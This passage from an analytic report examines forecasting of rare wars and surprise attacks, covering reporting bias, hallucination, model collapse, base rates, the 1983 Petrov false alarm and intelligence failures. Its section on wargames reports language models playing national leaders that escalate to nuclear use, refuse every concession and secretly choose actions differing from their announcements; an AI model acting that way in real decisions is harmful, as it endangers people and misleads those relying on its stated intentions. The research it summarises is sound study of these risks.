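Asking for a distribution does not remove the difficulty with the tail, however. The expected CRPS of a perfect forecast is the integral of F(x)(1 − F(x)), which is infinite whenever the mean is. If deaths have an upper limit, the expected score is finite, but the average over any realistic period still depends mainly on whether a giant war happened to occur. The shortage of cases limits other scores too. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a war with a billion deaths at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 10,000. The first forecast implies a 90 per cent chance of a century without such a war, and the second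 implies a 99 per cent chance. A century without one would therefore barely favour the second forecast, even though the first puts the yearly risk ten times as high.

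## What language models learn about rare events from text

Language models learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. Most months in the VIEWS data are peaceful, but people write far more about wars, crises and imagined nuclear exchanges than about quiet days. A language model might therefore expect catastrophes too often, which is the opposite of a conflict model's problem.

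### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often people mention something and how often it happens. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) links it to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers give the information listeners need and leave out the obvious. Few people write that grass is green, for example. People mention dramatic events disproportionately often. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news reports mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

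In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 country-months contain an outbreak of violence. If journalists write 500 articles about each outbreak and one about each quiet month, about half of the articles describe an outbreak, but only 0.2 per cent of the months contain one. A model that treated the frequency of articles as the frequency of events would overestimate the risk about 250-fold. Giving outbreaks 499 times the weight of quiet months in training has much the same effect. A developer who chose that weight can correct for it afterwards, but the same correction is hard to make for text because nobody knows how much more people write about war than about peace.

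Some evidence suggests that this bias reaches the models. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models reliably gave impossible events a low probability but were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The paper suggests reporting bias as one possible cause, since text hardly ever describes impossible events but describes unlikely ones too often.

Larger models may be less prone to reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on the typical colours of objects. Earlier work had shown that small models amplify reporting bias, but very large ones such as PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some of it. Colours are much simpler than wars, but text also states many frequencies outright, so a model can learn from one sentence how often interstate wars have begun, however many articles each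 war produced.

Novels, war plans and strategy papers also describe in detail events that never happened, such as nuclear wars between great powers. A language model trained on them can therefore give such a war a probability well above zero, which a logistic regression trained on past wars can't do. But these descriptions show only how writers imagine the war, not how often crises lead to one. Similarly, thousands of articles about the Cuban missile crisis provide evidence about only one crisis.

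### Facts that appear only once

Language models also make up facts, or hallucinate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that some hallucination is a statistical consequence of good training. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match the real frequencies. If 20 per cent of the facts people write down are absent from the training text, a calibrated model must leave about 20 per cent of its probability for statements that are not in that text. It cannot tell the few true ones from the many plausible false ones, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements.

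As *Innovation* (2026) restates the result, the hallucination rate roughly equals the missing probability mass. The Good-Turing estimate puts that mass at the share of facts seen exactly once. The proof assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more credible than another. The result therefore applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and much less to facts a model can infer from others.

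*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument by showing that a model that generated only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones. Wherever that sorting is hard, the generated text must contain errors, even if the training text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished training on it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. A model can avoid such errors by answering that it doesn't know, but they argue that most tests give no credit for this, which encourages guessing.

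A language model's accuracy about a rare event depends on how often the training text mentions the event, not on how often it happened. The attack on Pearl Harbor happened once, but the training text repeats its date so often that, by this argument, a model should rarely get it wrong. Errors are more likely for a detail that only one memoir or diplomatic cable records, such as what a general proposed during a minor border crisis. An analyst who asks a model for precedents could get a real crisis with an invented ending. Such errors have no particular direction, because the invented ending could be more peaceful or more violent than the real one.

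### Training on generated text

Much new text now comes from language models, and later models may train on it. Suppose that one document in 1,000 describes a crisis that ended when both sides quietly withdrew. A developer trains a model on 1,000 documents, uses it to write 1,000 new ones, trains the next model only on those, and repeats the process. Even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, the first generated set has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such crisis, and once a set contains none, no later model will produce one. The tenth generated set has about an 84 per cent chance of containing none. In the other 16 per cent of cases, such crises are on average about six times as common as in the original documents.

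Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse, although *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) lists several competing definitions, and the loss of real tail data is only one of them. Collapse also happens with continuous quantities. *ForTIFAI* (2025) repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous fit. The tails eventually disappear even with the standard estimator, and much faster when each fit contains extra error. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the end point as a variance close to zero, with almost every output near the average.

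The example depends on the developer discarding the original documents after the first round. If the developer keeps them in every training set, the crises they describe can't vanish from the data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reviews several studies in which accumulating real and generated data prevented complete collapse, and others in which fresh real data stabilised training. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later arguments that severe collapse requires strong assumptions and that collapse may be weaker in realistic training. Developers still have the older human text, so a total loss of the tail seems unlikely.

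A partial loss would also affect different events from those that conflict models miss. Model collapse first removes what is rare in text. World wars are written about often, so the first losses would be obscure cases, probably including many crises that ended quietly. Losing these could make a model predict more violence.

### Language models as national leaders

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of countries in a crisis. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

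The best-known results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

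At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

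Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of its games without one. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

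### What the games can't show

The 95 per cent figure comes from 20 games out of 21, so even allowing for sampling error, the true rate in games of this kind is very probably above 75 per cent. But a model that escalated may simply have been playing well, because Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated more, in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the games without a deadline and won none of those against other models.

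Every game also began in a severe crisis, so the results don't show how often such crises arise. No humans played, so the results don't show what human leaders would do either. Payne points out that the historical record is also a weak comparison, since it consists only of crises that ended without nuclear use.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

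Part of the gap comes from counting single decisions in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of such games would include it. That is only half of Payne's figure, and the rules probably explain much of the remaining gap.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute. They avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side also got an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead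 of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

The main rival explanation is a form of reporting bias. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training text. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the text. If the text alone caused escalation, League and Dawson's first two versions should have ended in escalation as well. Both explanations could be true, since an objective to win may lead models to draw on the threatening parts of the literature.

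Other changes in wording also have large effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion and much less when it emphasised norms. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine answered when it appeared as a move in an academic game. Even with identical wording, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. A model whose answers vary this much has no single rate of escalation to measure.

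Few studies compare language models with human players. Jensen and colleagues do not, but they cite a 2024 wargame about the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that such games should not inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. He is especially concerned about games in which a language model also decides what each move achieves, because the model's wording then determines what happens in the simulated world.

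### Predicting the opponent's next move

Payne's games also tested forecasting, because each model had to predict its opponent's action before choosing its own. The predictions were fairly accurate on average but wrong at some of the most important moments. In one game with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's 18 turns of restraint and predicted a purely conventional attack on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude was close to victory and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

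These failures resemble those of a model trained on data from an attacker's quiet years, but there are few cases, and the models' biases differed. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, Gemini overestimated it on average, and Claude had almost no overall bias.

### Scores on real questions

Language models now forecast real events about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on this benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions come from ACLED's conflict data. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. On the platform questions, a system from Cassi AI scored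 slightly better than the superforecasters' median forecast.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. A comparison with current human forecasts also suggests near parity. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

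We can learn very little from these averages about how well a system forecasts catastrophes. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared error of a probability, so a wrong probability raises the expected score by the square of the mistake. If the true risk is 1 per cent, a forecast of 0.1 per cent adds 0.000081. A forecast of 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent adds 0.01, over 100 times as much. A system could underestimate every 1 per cent risk tenfold and still match the superforecasters. To judge forecasts of rare events, we would need separate scores for a large number of low-probability questions.

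### Forecasts of rapid growth

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) provides the closest evidence on tails, because it asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. In one test, models forecast quantities such as territory and population in a simulated strategy game with wars and conquests. More capable models made better short-term forecasts. On the longest-term forecasts they tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and forecast quality across 28 models. More capable models still did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game, so a standard benchmark would have missed the problem.

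The errors came mainly from the upper end of the range. More capable models recognised accelerating growth and projected it further, so their forecasts were much too high when growth stopped. The same pattern appeared with simulated epidemics, COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. It did not appear when growth was linear, even if a crash followed.

When Merrill and colleagues told the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases, the more capable ones did better again, but telling them that the numbers showed hyperinflation made no difference. One model's response mentioned that a currency reform might stop Brazil's inflation, but its median forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

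Deaths in the early months of a war can multiply from month to month, as in an epidemic. If language models treat wars like epidemics, they will overestimate the deaths in many wars that are about to wind down, as the deadlier civil wars tend to do. However, Merrill and colleagues did not test the models on death tolls from real wars, and a high upper estimate is not always a mistake. For measles, the more capable models came closer to the actual peaks but lost more accuracy in the many ordinary seasons. The highest estimate the models had to give was the value they expected the outcome to exceed 10 per cent of the time. A war the size of the Second World War is much rarer than that, so a model could set this value too high and still give too little probability to the largest wars.

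### Overestimation and underestimation

The evidence for overestimation is strongest for rapidly growing quantities, where we can compare forecasts with real outcomes. Language models also readily choose nuclear threats and nuclear use in some wargames, but these choices don't show that they assign a high probability to nuclear war. Without human players for comparison, we also can't say that the models escalate too much. The evidence for underestimation is a handful of moves in Payne's games, where an opponent with a calm record suddenly struck.

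These results don't establish whether language models overestimate or underestimate the risk of a great war, which is the question that matters most to a government. Reporting bias is a reason to expect overestimation, but the forecasting scores suggest that current systems correct for much of that bias on ordinary questions. A planner should therefore not assume that a language model's bias towards catastrophe, if it has one, will cancel out the opposite bias of a conflict model.

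## Warning of surprise attack: base rates, false alarms and human judgement

A forecast of how many people a war will kill next month can be useful even if it is somewhat wrong, but a warning of surprise attack has to support a yes-or-no decision, often within hours, or within minutes if the weapons are nuclear. Surprise attacks are so rare that even with an excellent detector, nearly all alarms will be false.

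### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an attack comes on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A detector raises the alarm on 99 per cent of days with an attack and on 0.1 per cent of days without one. Over 100,000 days, there will be about one attack, and the detector will almost certainly catch it. It will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real.

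The general rule is

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99,999 and the ratio is 0.99/0.001, or 990, which gives a probability of 0.98 per cent. The alarm still raises the probability of an attack nearly a thousandfold. But for half of the alarms to be real, the detector could give only about one false alarm every 274 years.

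The result depends heavily on the starting odds. In a severe crisis, the risk of attack might be one in 1,000 on any given day, and the same alarm would then be right about half the time. But a crisis may also cause more false alarms, because both sides move their forces and hold exercises. If false alarms become ten times as common, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 9 per cent.

A second detector can help a great deal if its errors have different causes. When both detectors raise the alarm on an ordinary day, the chance of an attack is about 91 per cent if their errors are independent. If instead the second detector repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms, the chance is only 9 per cent.

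### Misses, false alarms and their costs

Most detectors calculate a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose that the scores follow one bell curve on quiet days and another, equally wide, on days with an attack, and that the curves are far enough apart to give the error rates above. Moving the threshold then gives these results:

| False alarms in 100,000 days | Attacks missed | Alarms that are real |
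|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 88% |

If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the setting with the least expected harm of the five gives one false alarm and misses an eighth of all attacks. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm, the best setting gives 100 false alarms. If it does a million times as much, the best setting gives 1,000.

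These ratios depend on what a government does when the alarm sounds. Waking a commander does almost no harm, so a 1 per cent chance of attack is enough reason to do it. Launching nuclear missiles at a false alarm would start the war that the warning system is meant to prevent. If doing so is 99 times as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack, a government should launch only when it is more than 99 per cent sure that the attack is real. Data on past attacks cannot supply these ratios. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, call deciding how bad each error would be "judgement", as opposed to "prediction", and expect judgement to become more valuable as machines make prediction easier.

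Even modest precautions can do harm. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that a precautionary deployment may look to the other side like preparation for war. The government that ordered it would then be reacting partly to the effects of its own response. Before acting on an AI's warning, the commentary suggests asking whether the response is visible and reversible.

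### Why testing can't settle the matter

All these calculations assume that we know how often the detector misses an attack. If it misses a share m of attacks, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − m)^n. A detector that misses 10 per cent has a 5.2 per cent chance of catching 28 in a row and a 4.7 per cent chance of catching 29. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than 10 per cent, we would therefore need to see it catch 29 real attacks out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if it missed one. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

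If attacks come on average once every 100,000 days, observing 29 of them would take nearly 8,000 years. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure. About eight years without an attack or an alarm would show, with the same confidence, that it is below 0.1 per cent. People can therefore have good evidence that a warning system rarely raises false alarms without knowing how many attacks it would miss.

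Simulated attacks can fill part of the gap. Engineers can try out a satellite that detects hot missile exhaust on test launches, which look much like hostile ones from space. A system meant to infer an enemy's plans is harder to test, because an exercise contains only attacks that the testers thought of. A real enemy may look for one that they didn't, as the adversary programs did against KataGo.

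### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that monitored Oko, a new Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Relations with the United States were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

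Chatham House, a British research institute, has reconstructed the incident, mostly from interviews with Petrov. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, which agreed, but bad weather prevented a visual check and no radar had confirmed a launch. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had put the odds at "50/50".

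He doubted the warning because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, launched from more than one base. The system was also new and unreliable, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. Even the high reliability rating made him suspicious, because he didn't think its warnings could be that reliable under those conditions.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the likely cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, which the designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted background light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite briefly lined up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight straight into the sensors. As one cloud after another did this, the system counted more launches.

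The false alarm was itself a rare event that nobody had seen in testing. A higher threshold would not have prevented it, because the warning already had the top rating. The five reported launches all had the same cause, so they were not five separate pieces of evidence. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a detector whose errors had different causes, using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

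The many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war probably exaggerate his role. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig said that Petrov was several layers down the chain of command, alerts went up the chain automatically, and false alarms were fairly common. He also said that Soviet leaders would have ordered a launch only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

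Petrov's reasoning is still a good example of what a person can add to a warning system. He asked whether the warning made sense as an American plan, which the satellites could not do. A programmer could have added a rule about the number of missiles, but, as Chatham House notes, nobody can write rules for every possibility. The same reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a real attack. Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike to destroy their command system, and an attacker who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small launches would have had a reason to begin with one.

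### Peacetime data and nuclear crises

Developers would train an AI early-warning system mostly on peacetime data. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for Chatham House, Messmer (2025) sees the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. There is little data on nuclear crises, so developers might train a system on other kinds of crisis, which would make it more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Messmer also thinks AI could reduce the danger by analysing sensor data faster, which would give leaders more time.

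Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drew up its policy on autonomous weapons, takes a harder line. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a debate in January 2025 between Scharre and Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official. Neither wanted AI to decide whether to launch. Mineiro argued that because a missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, any software that identifies it and works out its path sooner gives the president more time to think. Scharre replied that there is no training data for nuclear war. He argued that people can respond flexibly to new conditions but AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty", so a nuclear crisis is exactly where we should expect them to fail catastrophically.

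Mineiro and Scharre disagree partly because they are considering different tasks. A missile follows the same physics in a crisis as in a test, so the lack of past wars matters least for the work Mineiro has in mind. Scharre's objection is much stronger for a system that must judge an enemy's intentions.

His claim about novelty also fits some AI systems better than others. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed in the way he describes and gave no sign of an error. But language models now forecast real events, including many one-off ones, about as well as superforecasters, so it is no longer true that AI systems in general can't cope with new situations. Nobody has shown that AI systems can cope with a nuclear crisis, though, and the test-size problem makes that very hard to show.

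### Does command need another kind of inference?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that more data or computing power can't solve the problem, because it is one of logic. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases. Command in war, they argue, requires abduction, which finds the best explanation for what one observes, even if nothing like it has happened before. They hold that neither kind of inference can replace the other, so AI will be of limited use in battlefield and strategic command.

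Induction from the warning system's own rating would have led Petrov to conclude that the missiles were real. He instead inferred that the new system was faulty, because a fault explained the small number of reported missiles and the lack of radar detections better than an American attack did.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that machines can't do the second kind of inference. A program can compare explanations with the odds rule above, as long as someone lists them and estimates how well each fits the evidence. The hard part is thinking of the right explanation. Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow" AI, before language models were in wide use. A current language model can readily suggest that a satellite has mistaken sunlight for missiles, partly because its training data includes accounts of the 1983 false alarm. We would need experiments to find out whether it would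 produce an equally good explanation that nobody has written about.

Their other main argument is about undecidability, the mathematical result that for some kinds of question, no algorithm can answer every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to contain such questions, and war is far less orderly than a card game. But there is no good evidence that people can answer undecidable questions either, and a general only has to guess better than the enemy, which doesn't require a method that works in every possible war.

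Scharre's argument, like Hunter and Bowen's, depends on comparing machines with people. Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that people have the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgements are difficult. But sparse data are a problem for people too, and their record of anticipating surprise attacks is not encouraging.

### The surprises of 1941, 1973 and 2023

Germany surprised the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor six months later. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, as did Hamas on 7 October 2023, when it killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. According to Quillette's *Israel's Perfect Failure* (2025), every attacker since 1939 that sought surprise at the start of a war achieved it.

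Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence before an attack is ambiguous, and reforms made after one disaster decay before the next. Analysts often detect the relevant facts, but leaders dismiss their correct estimates. Betts thinks the usual remedies either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, for example, they will raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening.

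A note in the article describes a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, colleagues predicted war and the official denied it, and was reputedly "only wrong twice". That is a success rate of about 96 per cent, but the two errors were the world wars. A model trained to make as few errors as possible would also have predicted peace every year.

False alarms also make people less likely to believe whoever raised them. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did that October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues.

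Israel had even more information in 2023. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's security service, had obtained versions of the Hamas battle plan in 2018 and 2022 but did not consider it a realistic threat. In the summer of 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, noticed that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. She later warned in an email that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", as quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute. Her superiors called the plan "totally imaginative", according to Michel Wyss's article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

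On the night before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israeli intelligence received at least five warning signs. One was that 45 Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Officers dismissed this because about as many had become active at the same time a year earlier, and nothing had followed. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that they explained away the other signs in much the same way.

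Each of these dismissals was fairly reasonable on its own. Suppose the risk of a major attack that night was one in 10,000 before any signs appeared, and each sign was five times as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. One sign would raise the risk to only about one in 2,000. All five together would raise it to 24 per cent if they were independent, more than enough to justify waking the garrison. But if one routine exercise could have produced all five, they would count for little more than a single sign. The army's inquiry found that no single authority had all the information that night, and that an alert would probably have gone out if one had.

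Israeli intelligence also badly underestimated how large an attack could be. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) quotes the journalist Amos Harel, who wrote that the intelligence services did not believe Hamas could send thousands of fighters across the border at more than 100 points in a coordinated attack. Thousands did cross, and the attack far exceeded the upper limit of what the services expected. A decision tree has a similar limit, because it can't predict an outcome larger than the largest in its data.

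Knowing about this kind of mistake was not enough to prevent it. In 1973, Israeli intelligence relied on a fixed idea, known as "the conception", that its neighbours would not attack until they could hope to win. Bar (2024) recounts in *7 October* that two weeks before the 2023 attack, the commander of Unit 8200 circulated a letter warning that the error of 1973 could happen again. Israel also had a devil's advocate unit to challenge prevailing assessments, and its head reportedly issued four warnings in the three weeks before the attack. Wyss notes that such units are wrong most of the time, so people learn to treat their objections as a ritual.

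### Is the human record as bad as it looks?

These cases make people look worse at warning than they are, because failures are far more visible than successes. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that a successful warning can rarely be proved to have averted a disaster. If a defender detects the preparations and mobilises, the attacker may call off the attack, and the correct warning then looks like a false alarm. Wyss cites reports that Hamas planned to attack at Passover in 2023 but cancelled after noticing changes in the Israeli army's deployment. The army recorded a false alarm, so a model trained on that record would learn to treat the signs of a real planned attack as harmless.

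The claim about every attacker since 1939 has the same weakness, because it leaves out attackers who lost the element of surprise and gave up. American and British officials also publicly warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine before it began.

Researchers disagree about how clear the signs were before past disasters. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, starts from Betts's proposition that accurate signals always exist before a major failure. Ariel Levite, whom Wyss cites, objects that after an attack people see signals in facts that merely resemble what happened. For 2023, the evidence favours Wirtz. Lappin reports that an expert panel appointed by the army concluded in November 2025 that the surprise did not come from a lack of information.

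The sergeant's warning is good evidence that a person can recognise something unprecedented, but it gives little reason to expect an organisation to act on such a warning. Her superiors had to pick out one correct warning from many that had come to nothing, which is the same base-rate problem with analysts in place of detectors.

### How people learn about rare events

Experiments suggest one reason experienced officials discount such warnings. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 250 students chose repeatedly between pairs of doors. One door always lost them 4 points. The other lost them nothing 90 per cent of the time and 40 points the other 10 per cent, so the average loss was the same. Nobody told the students the odds, but they saw what was behind both doors after every choice. In the second half of the experiment they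 chose the risky door 79 per cent of the time, as though the large loss were rarer than it was.

Extreme outcomes are easier to remember, and this helped a little. In another version, the risky door gave 40 points 90 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, while the safe door always gave 36. The rare bad outcome was not extreme in this version, and participants chose the risky door 91 per cent of the time. Mason and colleagues reproduced the main pattern by assuming that people recall only about three past outcomes when they choose. An event that happens 10 per cent of the time will be missing from three random outcomes 73 per cent of the time.

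People make the opposite error when they read about a risk instead of living with it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Most people who read these odds take the certain loss, while most who learn them by trial and error take the gamble. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that experience also explains why South Koreans pay so little attention to North Korean missile tests, of which there were 147 between 1984 and March 2020.

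The contrast somewhat resembles the one between conflict models, which are trained on records of mostly quiet months, and language models, which are trained on descriptions. It suggests that an officer who has watched a quiet border for years may underrate the risk of attack, while a minister who has just read a vivid report may overrate it. But the experiments used small stakes and a 10 per cent risk, so they are only weak evidence of how professionals treat a risk of one in 100,000, which is so low that most officers have never experienced an attack.

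People also miss more targets when targets are rare. When researchers reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target. In effect, people raise their threshold when targets are rare. Software with a fixed threshold doesn't, which is an advantage in watching for attacks. The effect also means that an exercise in which half the cases contain an attack will make human watchers look much better than they would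 be in an ordinary year.

### People who check machines

The obvious compromise is to have a person check the machine's alarms. Suppose an officer checks the original detector's alarms and confirms 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. A confirmed alarm then has an 8 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. But if the officer trusts the machine and confirms all the real alarms and 90 per cent of the false ones, the chance hardly rises above 1 per cent.

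Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias. Scharre thinks it is especially dangerous in nuclear warning because a system might work well through years of peace, leading its operators to stop thinking for themselves, and then fail in its first real crisis. Messmer gives an example from a conventional war in 2003, when the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were supervising it.

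Chatham House estimates that Soviet officers had only eight to 15 minutes to check a warning. In that time, an operator can learn much more from independent evidence, such as a radar reading, than from a second look at the same screen.

Petrov was unusually well placed to resist automation bias. He knew the system's faults at first hand, and Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert who knew him, believed that nobody had trained him to accept a computer's assessment as final. He was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. A military could try to train more officers like him, but operators of a system that rarely gives false alarms get little practice in recognising them.

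Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that military AI should show its uncertainty and encourage people to question it. The display in Petrov's bunker did the opposite. It flashed the word "LAUNCH" and showed the alarm's reliability as high. An estimate that the alarm had a 1 per cent chance of being real would have been more useful, but the system could have produced one only if its designers had known how often sunlight could look like a missile.

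## Methods for adding the missing tail, and decisions that do not depend on it

A model needs outside information to learn about wars larger than any in its data. Reweighting adds none, because it only changes how much the recorded cases count. Other methods do add it, and some work well for rainfall or road traffic. But each relies on an assumption about events beyond the record, and for war there are hardly any cases to check it against. A government can also look for plans that turn out tolerably well whatever the tail is like.

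### Fitting a curve to the largest cases

Extreme value theory deliberately ignores most of the data. An analyst picks a threshold, u, keeps only the wars with more deaths than that, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y > u + x, given that Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

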